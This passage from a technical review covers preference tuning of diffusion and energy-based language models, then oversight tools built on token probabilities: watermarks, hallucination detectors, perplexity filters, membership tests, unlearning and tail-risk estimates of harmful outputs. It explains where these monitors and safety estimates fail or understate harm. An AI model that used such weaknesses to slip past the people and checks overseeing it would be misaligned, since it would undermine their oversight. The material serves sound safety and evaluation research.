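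| LLaDA, MATH500 | 36.9 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| LLaDA, HumanEval-Plus | 30.9 | 34.6 | 38.6 | 39.2 |
| LLaDA, MBPP | 36.5 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 43.3 |

Centring is closer to the theory and helps greatly on Dream, but it doesn't help consistently on LLaDA. *GDSD* suggests that centring fits the training reward more closely and may overfit.

### Relative score policy optimisation

Relative score policy optimisation (RSPO) uses the ELBO again, but with the reward as a target for it. At the KL-regularised optimum, an answer's log-ratio is r/β − log Z. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average over a group of answers to the same prompt from both sides. This cancels Z, so the centred log-ratio should equal the centred reward divided by β.

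RSPO estimates each answer's log-ratio as the difference between two per-token ELBOs, then centres it within the group to get δ. It weights the answer's update by A − λδ, where A is the answer's advantage and λ is a constant. This weight shrinks as δ approaches A/λ and changes sign beyond it, whereas GRPO without clipping would keep moving the answer's probability in the same direction. Centring also removes errors shared across the group, as ELBO-KTO's baseline does, but not the part of the ELBO's gap that differs between answers. The proof covers only a single update on a fixed batch, so it doesn't show that training converges.

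In practice the target is very far away. The main experiments use λ = 0.01, so an advantage of 0.5 implies a centred log-ratio of 50 per token, or a factor of 10²¹ in probability for every token. The feedback probably works by limiting extreme values, such as wrong answers whose ELBO has collapsed. It does seem to matter, because training on Sudoku with λ = 0 levelled off at a lower reward than with λ = 0.01. Training with λ = 1 also did worse than with 0.01.

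With 256-token answers, RSPO scored 92.1% on Sudoku, where the test solutions never appeared in training, and 78.8% on Countdown. Its 66-point lead on Sudoku is over weak baselines, which don't include ESPO, SPG or GDSD. In its own tests, GDSD with centring scored 92.0% on Sudoku and 80.5% on Countdown at the same length. In mathematics, RSPO scored 82.6% on GSM8K and 42.1% on MATH500.

### Measuring drift separately

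RSPO and GDSD both produce numbers that resemble a log-ratio, but neither number gives the KL divergence directly. RSPO centres its log-ratios by subtracting their average, which is the quantity that estimates the divergence. The spread of the log-ratios is a partial substitute. For small changes, half the variance of the exact whole-answer log-ratios is close to the KL divergence, but Yu and colleagues caution that their measured spread, which is based on ELBOs, is only a proxy. GDSD can add a penalty on the difference from the reference model's predictions. The uncentred difference, averaged over masks with the usual weights, is the ELBO log-ratio, so it has the same unknown gap from the exact log-ratio.

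Developers can instead measure drift after training, using a method too slow to run at every update. For text models, they can compute the path divergence on a few thousand new outputs. For flow models trained with DiffusionNFT, they can compare velocities along memoryless paths, as with Adjoint Matching. Apart from sampling error, both methods give upper bounds on the drift for the sampler used in the measurement.

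Counting how often a feature appears in each model's outputs gives a lower bound on the KL divergence of the tuned model from the reference model, and needs only samples. If a flattering opening appears in 1% of the reference model's answers and 30% of the tuned model's, the divergence is at least 0.78 nats, whatever else has changed. A low bound is weak evidence that the models are close, since they may differ in features that weren't counted.

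## Energy-based models and the normalising constant

Energy-based models have the opposite strengths to diffusion models: comparing two answers to a prompt is easy and exact, but drawing one at random takes a long search. In logarithms, the likelihood of an answer y to a prompt x is

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = -E(x, y) - \log Z(x)$$

According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026), training methods for energy-based models differ mainly in how they avoid or approximate the normalising constant, Z. Only some alignment methods need Z to work.

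### What happens to Z in each method

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, A, B and C, with energies 1, 2 and 3 under the reference model, and training lowers B's energy from 2 to 0. This raises the normalising constant Z from 0.553 to 1.418.

| Output | Reference energy | Reference probability | Policy energy | Policy probability | True ratio | Ratio from energies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
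| A | 1 | 0.665 | 1 | 0.259 | 0.39 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.705 | 2.88 | 7.39 |
| C | 3 | 0.090 | 3 | 0.035 | 0.39 | 1 |

DPO uses the difference between two log-ratios. If people preferred B to A, the true log-ratios are 1.06 and −0.94, which differ by 2. The energies alone give 2 and 0, which also differ by 2. Each model's Z cancels because both answers have the same prompt, so the DPO loss can be computed exactly without sampling.

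SimPO loses this property because it divides each log-likelihood by the answer's length. With answers of 25 and 20 tokens and a log Z of 100, the constant contributes −4 to one value and −5 to the other, which shifts the difference between them by 1. KTO scores one answer at a time, so the difference between the two models' log Z remains unless the baseline happens to remove it.

In PPO, the ratio of new to old probability depends on the normalising constants of both models. Suppose the reference model generated the batch and A is a bad answer. PPO should stop lowering A's probability once the ratio falls below 0.8, and the true ratio is already 0.39. But the ratio computed from the energies alone is 1, so training would keep lowering A's probability. The KL divergence has the same problem, with a true value of 0.47 but a value of 1.41 when computed from the energies alone. Adding 5 to all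 the policy's energies would leave every probability unchanged but lower the computed divergence to −3.59.

A plain policy gradient works better. With advantages A(y), it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[A(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[A(y)\,\nabla E(y)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[A(y)\big]\,\nabla \log Z$$

The last term vanishes if the advantages average to zero. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within every group, so the term cancels exactly. An energy-based policy could therefore use REINFORCE with a group baseline and one update per batch, but not PPO's ratios. The remaining term is the gradient of the expected reward only if the outputs are sampled from the model itself.

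### Markov chains and their bias

Drawing outputs from the model is the difficult part. The standard tool is a Markov chain, which starts with some output and makes many small random changes. In the simplest version of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the chain always accepts a proposed change that lowers the energy, and accepts one that raises the energy by d with probability e^(−d). Z cancels here too, as Dai and Du point out, because the rule compares two outputs. After enough steps, the chain visits each output in proportion to its probability.

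A chain can need a very large number of steps before its samples reflect the model. Suppose a model makes "she sells" and "they sell" equally likely, and the chain changes one word at a time. To move between them, it must pass through "she sell" or "they sells". If the energy of these two phrases is 10 higher, the chain accepts such a step about once in 22,000 attempts. Fewer than one chain in twenty would leave its starting phrase within 1,000 steps, so the samples would mostly reflect where the chains started.

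For continuous data, Langevin dynamics repeatedly moves each sample down the energy's gradient and adds noise. With a fixed step size, the samples remain biased however long it runs. For a one-dimensional normal distribution with variance 1, a step size of 0.5 gives samples with a variance of 1.33. A Metropolis test after each step would remove the bias, but Dai and Du note that many training methods skip the test and stop after a fixed number of steps.

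Biased samples also bias the policy gradient, even though the normalising constant cancels exactly. Suppose only B earns a reward and training can adjust the reference model's three energies separately. The correct gradient raises A's energy at a rate of 0.163 and C's at 0.022. If short chains produce all three outputs equally often, both rates become 0.111, so C's energy rises five times too fast.

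One can also search for a single output with the lowest energy, as some planners do with world models. This avoids Markov chains, but it doesn't produce a distribution over outputs, so there is no meaningful KL divergence.

### Autoregressive models are energy-based models

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows that every autoregressive model corresponds to exactly one energy-based model with the same distribution, up to how the energy is divided among the tokens. Converting an autoregressive model π to an energy-based one is trivial, since −log π is an energy with Z = 1. Converting in the other direction requires looking ahead, because the next token's logit must equal the token's own contribution plus the logarithm of a sum over all possible continuations.

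Suppose the two-token texts AA, AB, BA and BB have energies 1, 3, 2 and 2. The values of e^(−E) add up to 0.418 for texts that begin with A and 0.271 for those that begin with B. The logarithms of these sums, −0.873 and −1.307, are the first token's logits, so the text begins with A 61% of the time. For a text of T tokens from a vocabulary of size V, converting an autoregressive model into an energy takes on the order of VT operations, while the reverse takes on the order of V^T. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) compares this to paying the same debt in instalments or all at once at the end.

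The KL-regularised optimum in preference tuning is an energy-based model with energy −log π_ref − r/β, and preference tuning trains an autoregressive model to approximate it. Blondel and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the two is at most 2T times the largest error in any logit, where T is the number of tokens. For 256 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the bound is 5.12 nats, which is a weak guarantee.

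Blondel and colleagues ran experiments with vocabularies and texts small enough to compute Z exactly. The autoregressive and energy-based Transformers had similar losses throughout training and reached the same final loss. But the equivalence between the two models assumes that both networks can represent any function. The paper acknowledges that the autoregressive network's task is harder, because it must summarise all possible continuations from the preceding tokens alone.

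### Energy-Based Transformers

In *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) avoid computing Z or running long Markov chains. Their text model assigns an energy to a context paired with a candidate prediction for the next token. The prediction starts as random noise, and a few steps of gradient descent on the energy improve it. Training compares the final prediction with the true token using the ordinary cross-entropy loss and differentiates through all the descent steps.

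The final prediction is a distribution over tokens, so DPO and PPO could use its probabilities. But if the starting noise stays random, a text's true probability is an average over starting points, and by Jensen's inequality the log-likelihood from one starting point is too low on average.

The energy-based models improved up to 35% faster than a standard Transformer as data, size or other resources grew. Taking extra descent steps and choosing the lowest-energy prediction from several improved perplexity by up to 29%. One model had a slightly worse perplexity than its Transformer counterpart on the pretraining data (33.4 against 31.4), but a better one on three of four other datasets, including GSM8K (43.3 against 49.6).

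These trends are promising, but they don't amount to a practical advantage. *Transformers Energized*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the energy-based model needs about 10 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach the same perplexity, and that its perplexity improves only 3% faster per unit of added computation. The largest model had 800 million parameters. Gladstone and colleagues also report that training is unstable when step sizes are poorly chosen, and that the models have difficulty with data that have many separate modes.

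Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEBFM*, went slightly further, to 1.03 billion parameters. Their network uses the energy to adjust a hidden vector, and an ordinary softmax layer then predicts the next token from it. The adjustment is a single gradient step without noise, although they call it Markov chain sampling. On two of the three training corpora, the model matched a GPT-style baseline after training on 1.04 and 1.61 billion fewer tokens. However, each token takes more computation because the network must also process the hidden vectors and compute the gradient. The model looks more like an autoregressive model with an extra optimisation step than a classical energy-based model.

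### EMBR

Energies can also help to align models that are not energy-based. *Energy Matching based Preference Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (Shankar, 2026) presents EMBR, which trains a diffusion model to match the energy of the KL-regularised optimum. Like RSPO, EMBR uses the fact that, at this optimum, an answer's log-ratio minus r/β equals −log Z for every answer. In the earlier example with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the difference is −0.77 for all three answers. EMBR penalises squared deviations of this difference from a constant. The answers can come from any source that covers all the possible outputs, so the method also works on old data.

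EMBR-E trains a small network to predict the target's normalising constant, Z. EMBR-C subtracts the same quantity computed for a second answer to the prompt, which cancels Z exactly. GDSD instead cancels it by centring over the vocabulary. The cancellation removes only the target's constant. Both EMBR versions still use the ELBO for the diffusion model's own log-likelihood, so their loss is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the correct loss.

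EMBR-U is an attempt to fix this. It uses lower and upper bounds on each of the four log-likelihoods in a pair to find a range that must contain the mismatch, and the loss is the square of the endpoint further from zero. If the bounds on each log-likelihood are 2 apart, the range has a width of 8. A range from −4 to 4 gives a loss of 16, even if the true mismatch is zero. Training can lower this loss by narrowing the policy's bounds, which is a sensible incentive.

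However, Shankar uses *SPG*'s upper-bound formula, again without the large constant that makes the bound valid. The omission is harmless for *SPG*'s gradient, but it matters for EMBR-U, which squares the result. It removes the guarantee, though including the constant would make the loss nearly useless.

The table shows accuracy with 256-token answers, in per cent. Shankar took the d1 figures from earlier publications.

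| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 76.7 | 32.4 | 37.8 |
| d1 | 81.1 | 38.6 | 36.0 |
| EMBR-E | 82.3 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| EMBR-C | 81.2 | 38.1 | 35.1 |
| EMBR-U | 83.1 | 37.1 | 40.1 |

For the offline test, Shankar collected answers from a d1 model during its training and used them as a fixed dataset. EMBR-U scored 68.5% on GSM8K, compared with 58.2% for ELBO-based DPO. But LLaDA without this training scored 68.7% with 128-token answers and more with longer ones, so the offline methods seem to have made LLaDA worse at such mathematics problems, or at best no better.

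### Diffusion-Gibbs Alignment

Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs via Energy-Based Gibbs Alignment*, train a separate energy network alongside the diffusion model. Each round of Diffusion-Gibbs Alignment (DGA) has two stages:

1. The diffusion model writes several answers to a prompt, and a checker scores them. The energy network learns to give the better answer in each pair a lower energy, using the Bradley–Terry model, so Z cancels.
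2. Each answer gets a weight proportional to exp(−E/α), where α is a temperature, and the weights for a prompt add up to 1. The diffusion model then trains on the answers with its ordinary denoising loss. DGA caps the weights and adds a KL penalty on the predictions for masked tokens.

This procedure departs slightly from the theory. Fan and colleagues wanted the combination of the diffusion model and the energy to match the KL-regularised optimum. Once the energy equals the suitably scaled negative reward, the combination does this without any change to the diffusion model. The second stage nevertheless trains the diffusion model to imitate the combination, which amounts to reward-weighted fine-tuning with a learned reward. Each round reweights the current model, so the effect accumulates, and the KL penalty has to limit it.

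With 256-token answers, DGA raised LLaDA's accuracy from 6.7% to 94.1% on Sudoku, from 19.5% to 73.5% on Countdown, from 76.7% to 83.5% on GSM8K and from 32.4% to 40.2% on MATH500. GDSD scored higher than DGA on Countdown at this length. Fan and colleagues also claim better coding results than d-TreeRPO, a method that explores a tree of continuations, but their results table has no coding scores for d-TreeRPO. Training took 17.5 hours with DGA, 52.8 with d-TreeRPO and 14.2 with d1's algorithm.

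The learned energy seems to contribute to accuracy. Replacing it with the checker's raw reward lowered GSM8K accuracy with 512-token answers from 84.8% to 79.2%. A pass/fail reward gives all correct answers the same weight, while an energy can give some of them more weight than others.

### Matching one token at a time

Pseudo-likelihood also avoids computing Z, by replacing the probability of a text with the product of each token's probability given all the others. Each factor's normalising constant is a sum over only the vocabulary at one position. A masked diffusion model can estimate a factor by masking only that factor's token.

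*PADRE* (Shankar, 2026) trains these single-token probabilities to match those of the KL-regularised optimum. It relies on a theorem that two distributions are identical if all their single-token conditionals agree and every text has nonzero probability.

The theorem can fail without the second condition. Suppose a model only ever writes "she sells" or "they sell". Each word then determines the other, so every conditional probability is 1, whether the model writes the phrases equally often or in a ratio of nine to one. Real models give "she sell" a small positive probability, so the theorem applies, but the conditionals still give almost no information about which phrase is more common. People usually compare long answers that differ in many places, and these pose the same problem.

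Pseudo-likelihood isn't a bound either. For the earlier two-token text AB, the pseudo-likelihood is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, while the random-order sampler's true probability is 0.25. According to Dai and Du, pseudo-likelihood handles long-range structure poorly because it never trains a model to predict a token while its neighbours are unknown.

Shankar's results in mathematics are nevertheless strong. The best version, which also masks random tokens in the prompt, reached 87.3% on GSM8K and 42.4% on MATH500, compared with 82.1% and 40.2% for d1. The measured accuracy of the probability estimates is harder to interpret, because the sample was small and the comparison is between a whole-text estimate and single-token ones. d1's one-step estimate had a KL divergence from the true distribution of 2.87 on GSM8K and 3.15 on MATH500, while the average divergence for PADRE's single-token probabilities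 was about 1 or less.

Computing every conditional separately takes one forward pass per token. Shankar offers two faster approximations, which scored 83.6% and 84.8% on GSM8K, but concedes that they have the same theoretical problem as earlier likelihood estimates. Shankar did not test the method on Sudoku and suspects that it might work poorly on such puzzles.

### Is an explicit energy easier to oversee?

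Gladstone and colleagues present the energy as a built-in check on a model's predictions, which suggests that a human overseer could also use it to decide which answers to check first. The best evidence for this comes from DGA. Across 2,000 of the trained policy's answers to GSM8K problems, the average energy was −2.7 for correct answers and 1.6 for incorrect ones, and the correlation between energy and correctness was −0.82. Of the quarter with the lowest energies, 96.7% were correct, compared with roughly 84% of the policy's answers in the main tests.

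But the energy is a single number, which doesn't show why an output received that score. In DGA, the energy is in effect a reward model trained to predict the checker's score, so it is no easier to inspect than any other reward model.

Energies for different prompts also have no common zero. Adding a different constant to each prompt's energies would not change DGA's ranking loss, the DPO loss or the predictions of an Energy-Based Transformer. Z cancels for the same reason. Gladstone and colleagues found lower energies for easy tokens such as "the" than for hard ones such as "fox", which is encouraging, but the training loss does not require this pattern. OpenEBFM's loss depends only on the energy's slope at the starting point, so the energy's value may mean very little.

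The more serious problem is that the model can assign low energy to outputs that never appeared in training. Suppose the three-output example has a fourth output, D, that was not in the training data, and the network gives it an energy of −2. If the other three outputs keep their reference energies, D has a probability of 93%. The DPO loss on pairs of A, B and C doesn't change, because Z cancels. In an autoregressive model, a developer could see the probabilities of A, B and C fall from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, but in an energy-based model their energies stay the same. A short Markov chain may also miss D in testing, and a better sampler may find it later.

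Experiments with Energy-Based Transformers show a milder version of this. Gladstone and colleagues found that a model trained without random noise explores only paths that lead straight to the minimum, which leaves the energy elsewhere "poorly defined". On one out-of-distribution dataset, extra descent steps improved that model's perplexity by 17.2%. When it also generated several predictions and kept the one with the lowest energy, the improvement was 17.0%, so the energy didn't help with the choice. With training noise, adding this selection step raised the improvement from 7.2% to 18.7%.

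Explicit energies are useful because they can be added together. If a developer adds 5 to the energy of every output that a safety classifier flags, each flagged output becomes about 148 times less likely relative to the unflagged ones, whatever the value of the normalising constant Z. The safety term stays separate from the rest of the model, so developers can test or replace it without retraining the model. This only works if the sampler is accurate, and it doesn't suppress dangerous outputs that the classifier misses.

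## Oversight tools that read token probabilities

Developers keep using token probabilities after training ends. The probabilities help them recognise a model's text later, pick out answers that need checking, and estimate how often the model will do something dangerous. The tools differ in which probability they need:

| Tool | Probability it uses |
|---|---|
| Watermark | Next-token distribution while the model writes |
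| Confidence or hallucination measure | Next-token distribution while the model writes |
| Yes/no grader | Next-token distribution after a question |
| Perplexity filter | Likelihood of a given prompt |
| Membership test | Likelihood of a possible training text |
| Unlearning loss | Likelihood of a text the model should forget |
| Estimate of rare harm | Likelihood of harmful outputs under two models |

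In a masked diffusion model, a token's probability depends on which other tokens are still blank. In the earlier two-token example, the network gives B a probability of 0.2 while A is blank and 0.8 once A is visible, so B's probability depends on the chosen filling order.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's text. In the red-green scheme, the program uses the previous token and a secret key to mark a fixed share of the vocabulary, usually a quarter or a half, as green and the rest as red. It then adds a constant δ to the logits of the green tokens. If a green and a red token each have probability 0.5, δ = 2 raises the green one to 0.88.

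To test a text, someone with the key recomputes each token's colour and counts the green ones. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens has about 50 green tokens, and a count of 80 would be 4.9 standard deviations above that. The detector never runs the language model, so it works the same way for any architecture.

Adding the watermark is harder in a diffusion model, because the previous token may still be blank when the sampler fills a position. *LR-DWM* (2026), which proposes a more efficient watermark for these models, cites this lack of a fixed left-to-right order as the reason existing methods don't transfer directly. One workaround is to mark only the tokens whose left neighbour is already known. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) tested this workaround on answers of 150 to 300 tokens and detected 63% of LLaDA's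 watermarked texts and 49% of Dream's, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Their own method uses the network's predictions for the neighbours that are still blank. Let G(u, v) be 1 if token v is green after token u, and 0 otherwise. The logit of token v at position i then rises by

$$\delta\left[\sum_u p_{i-1}(u)\, G(u,v) \;+\; \sum_w G(v,w)\, p_{i+1}(w)\right]$$

The first sum is the usual boost, averaged over the possible left neighbours. If the network assigns probability 0.7 to "she" and 0.3 to "they", and "sells" is green only after "she", then "sells" gets a boost of 0.7δ. The second sum favours tokens that are likely to make the next token green.

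With this method, the same detector found 99% of the texts from both models. The method lowered average accuracy on six benchmarks from 50.4% to 50.1% for Dream and from 59.4% to 56.0% for LLaDA. Detection remained strong after random changes to up to 30% of the words.

These tests filled positions in random order, the order in which the workaround does worst. In strict left-to-right order, Gloaguen and colleagues found almost no difference between the two methods, so the advantage may be smaller for samplers that work in short blocks. Samplers that rewrite tokens are also harder to handle, because changing one token can change the colour of the next. *Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have also tried watermarking masked diffusion models with distortion-free methods, which leave the model's average output distribution unchanged.

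### Confidence and hallucination measures

The simplest confidence measure for an autoregressive model is the average log-probability of the tokens in its answer. Another is the average entropy, −Σ p log p, of its next-token distributions. With two possible tokens, entropy is 0.69 nats when they are equally likely and 0.06 when one has probability 0.99. High entropy in a name or date can be a sign that it is made up.

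A diffusion model makes a prediction for every position at every step. An answer of 128 tokens written in 128 steps therefore comes with 16,384 entropies instead of 128, and most of them are uninformative. Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, use only the entropy of each token at the moment the sampler fills it in, and give later steps more weight:

$$\text{TRE} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{t}{T} \sum_{i \text{ filled at step } t} H_t(i)$$

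A token with an entropy of 0.7 adds 0.66 to the total if the sampler fills it at step 120 of 128, but only 0.07 at step 12. Most of the improvement comes from choosing the right tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the late-step entropy of all tokens separated hallucinated from correct answers with an AUROC of 64.0%, compared with 82.2% for TRE and 81.1% for TRE without the time weights. (AUROC is the chance that a random hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a random correct one, so guessing gives 50%.)

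Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeMTS*, instead train a classifier on the whole grid of entropies, along with the network's internal representations of the tokens. The table gives average AUROC over three question-answering datasets, in per cent:

| Method | Needs labelled answers | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | No | 54.9 | Not tested |
| Semantic entropy, from several answers | No | 55.9 | 62.8 |
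| TRE | No | 82.7 | 81.1 |
| DeMTS | Yes | 87.3 | 87.4 |

The trained classifier is better when developers have labelled answers from the same task. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, its average fell to 73.5%. They didn't include TRE in their comparison, but TRE needs no training, so it is probably the safer choice for unfamiliar questions.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks, including translation and summarisation. It scored each confidence measure by how much average quality improves when the least confident answers are discarded, where 0 is equivalent to discarding at random and 1 to discarding in the best possible order. On LLaDA 1.5, perplexity scored 0.09 and the ELBO per token scored 0.16. The average log-probability of the tokens, each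 taken at the moment the sampler committed to it, scored 0.33.

If the sampler picks positions by a deterministic rule, that last measure is DUEL's exact log-likelihood divided by the answer's length. It also works on DiffusionGemma, where the usual estimate from masked copies is impossible because the model has no mask token. The best method that compares several complete answers without using their probabilities scored 0.36. Vazhentsev and colleagues came close to the strongest methods of this kind, with about a hundredth of the extra running time, by combining the commitment probabilities with a measure of how much the draft changed during denoising.

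Yes/no graders are easier to adapt. A developer gives a model an answer, adds a question such as "Is this safe?", and reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, the grade is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. With a diffusion model, the developer can put a single blank after the question and read the same two probabilities there. A single blank has only one filling order, so the model can compute them exactly in one forward pass. If the grader also has to write an explanation, the probability of "yes" depends on how much of the explanation is already visible.

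### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter flags prompts that don't look like normal text, such as nonsense strings that a program has generated to confuse a model. An average log-probability of −2 per token gives a perplexity of 7.4, and −7 gives 1,097. The developer sets the threshold by measuring the perplexity of ordinary prompts.

A diffusion model's ELBO overstates perplexity, and the estimate can be noisy for a short prompt if it uses only a few random masks. But a perplexity filter scores only the prompt, so a developer can run a small autoregressive model as the filter in front of a diffusion model. A separate model doesn't work for measuring confidence in the diffusion model's answers. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that GPT-2's perplexity was an unreliable guide to whether those answers were good.

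### Membership tests and memorised text

Auditors use membership tests to find out whether a model was trained on a particular text, such as a medical record. For an autoregressive model, the basic score is the text's log-likelihood, since training on a text raises it. Common phrases also have high likelihoods, so a better score subtracts the log-likelihood under a model that hasn't seen the text. For example, a record whose log-likelihood rises from −230 to −200 during fine-tuning is more likely to have been in the fine-tuning data than one that rises from −205 to −200.

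In a diffusion model, the tester can choose which tokens to blank out. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) introduced the first test designed for these models, SAMA, which compares how well the fine-tuned and reference models restore many random selections of tokens. Jun and No (2026), in *JUMP*, instead blank out the tokens that are hardest for the reference model to predict, because those show the largest difference between texts that were in the training data and texts that weren't. They then compare both models' predictions for all these tokens at once and cap each token's contribution.

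They fine-tuned LLaDA and Dream on 1,000 documents from each of six sources and tried to tell these from 1,000 others:

| Test | Forward passes per text | AUROC, LLaDA | AUROC, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMA | 32 | 0.819 | 0.851 |
| JUMP | 3 | 0.902 | 0.942 |
| JUMP without the reference model | Not given | 0.609 | 0.638 |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, JUMP's detection rate for LLaDA's training documents ranged from 10% for Hacker News posts to 80% for Wikipedia. The test is only a little better than guessing if the auditor doesn't have the model from before fine-tuning, so outside auditors need the developer's cooperation or an openly available base model.

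*Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (Shailesh K, 2026) trains a classifier on a model's restoration losses at four masking rates, together with other internal measurements. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the classifier identified 27.4% of the training texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 4.9% for SAMA. Removing the losses reduced the classifier's performance more than removing any other group of measurements.

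The gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood matters little in these tests, because the tester only needs a score that differs between seen and unseen texts and can set the threshold on texts known to be unseen. However, the results are for small fine-tuning sets. According to Shailesh K, earlier work on autoregressive models found that standard loss-based tests mostly fail to identify pretraining data.

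The standard test of whether a model can reproduce a training text supplies the beginning and checks whether the model continues it word for word. On tests of this kind, *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that diffusion models leak much less personal information than autoregressive ones. But *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (Wang and Asokan, 2026) shows that such tests considerably understate what diffusion models have memorised, because these models can also use text that comes after the missing part. Luo and colleagues also prove that generating in finer steps makes exact reproduction more likely, which is another reason to repeat tests when a provider changes the number of steps.

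### Unlearning losses

Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training texts without retraining the model from scratch. For an autoregressive model, the simplest loss is the log-likelihood of the unwanted text, which training lowers while a second term preserves the model's performance on everything else. Replacing the log-likelihood with the ELBO creates the same weakness as in DPO's treatment of rejected answers, because the bound can fall while the likelihood stays the same.

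Masked Diffusion Unlearning (MDU) avoids the ELBO by changing the network's predictions directly. A frozen copy of the model, the anchor, receives the partly masked answer but not the question. Training brings the model's predictions closer to the anchor's, so that the model answers as if it had not received the question. Garber and Tirer (2026), in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, point out that random masking can leave the secret visible to the anchor, and that training then stalls on the tokens that matter most. In their version, the anchor receives none of the answer.

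They also reverse the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. MDU minimises KL(model ‖ anchor), which has a very weak gradient where the model is nearly certain. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the model gives the secret one a probability of 0.999 while the anchor gives it 0.5. The gradient with respect to the secret token's logit is 0.007 with KL(model ‖ anchor) and 0.499 with KL(anchor ‖ model), about 70 times as large.

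### Why a lower bound can't show that an output is rare

After unlearning or safety training, a developer may want to claim that the model produces a certain text less than once in a million attempts. To support this claim, the developer needs an upper bound on the text's probability, but the ELBO gives a lower bound.

Suppose a model writes a dangerous two-token text with probability 0.01 in one filling order and 10⁻¹⁰ in the other. A sampler that picks the order at random produces the text with probability 0.005. The ELBO averages the logarithms, which corresponds to a probability of 10⁻⁶, so an auditor who treated it as the log-likelihood would report a probability 5,000 times too low. Because the ELBO is a lower bound, a high value can prove that an output is too common, but a very low value doesn't prove that it is rare. An evidence upper bound could prove that, but the constant that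 makes SPG's version valid also makes it too loose to help.

Exact likelihoods solve this for a single text, but a model can usually express the same dangerous instructions in many ways, so the probability of any one wording is only a lower bound on the probability that the model gives those instructions. This applies to autoregressive models too. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts how risks grow with the number of queries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out that the 2025 paper uses the probability of one fixed text as a stand-in for the probability of harm, because sampling took too much compute.

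Sampling does give an upper limit, and it works for any architecture. If harmful outputs have probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 10,000 draws is harmful, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful outputs is about 3 in 10,000. This limit holds only for the prompts and sampler that the developer tested, and only if the judge recognises harmful outputs. At that rate, a service with a million similar queries a day could still produce about 300 harmful answers daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million draws with no harmful output. One chip running DiffusionGemma at its reported speed of 1,500 tokens per second would need about half an hour to write 10,000 answers of 256 tokens one after another,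 and about six days to write 3 million.

Most evaluations draw far fewer samples. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

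### Estimating rarer events

Importance sampling can estimate small probabilities from fewer draws. Angell and colleagues take an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the difference:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(y_j \mid x)}{q(y_j \mid x)}\, h(y_j)$$

Here π is the original model, q is the altered copy, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If 250 of the copy's 500 answers are harmful and the original model is 0.0002 times as likely as the copy to write each of them, the estimate is 0.0001. In the experiments, the method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws, including when it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 draws.

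The method needs exact likelihoods under both models, and the copy must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. The published checks leave out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so estimates such as the 5 × 10⁻¹² reported for one request to Phi-4 have not been directly confirmed. Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request. In one case, an ordinary rephrasing raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 0.19.

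With a diffusion model, using ELBOs in the ratio would bias the estimate, because each ELBO falls below the log-likelihood by a gap that can differ between the two models. If the gap is 5 nats larger under the original model than under the copy, the estimate is 148 times too low. Ratios of path probabilities would avoid this, because their average over paths gives the correct probability of harm. But the two models must be able to fill positions in the same orders. If each always starts with its most confident position and these differ, every weight is zero, and so is the estimate, however dangerous the original model is. A developer could prevent this by letting the original model choose the positions and the copy choose the tokens. Angell and colleagues tested only autoregressive models, so it is unclear how many samples this method would need with a diffusion model.

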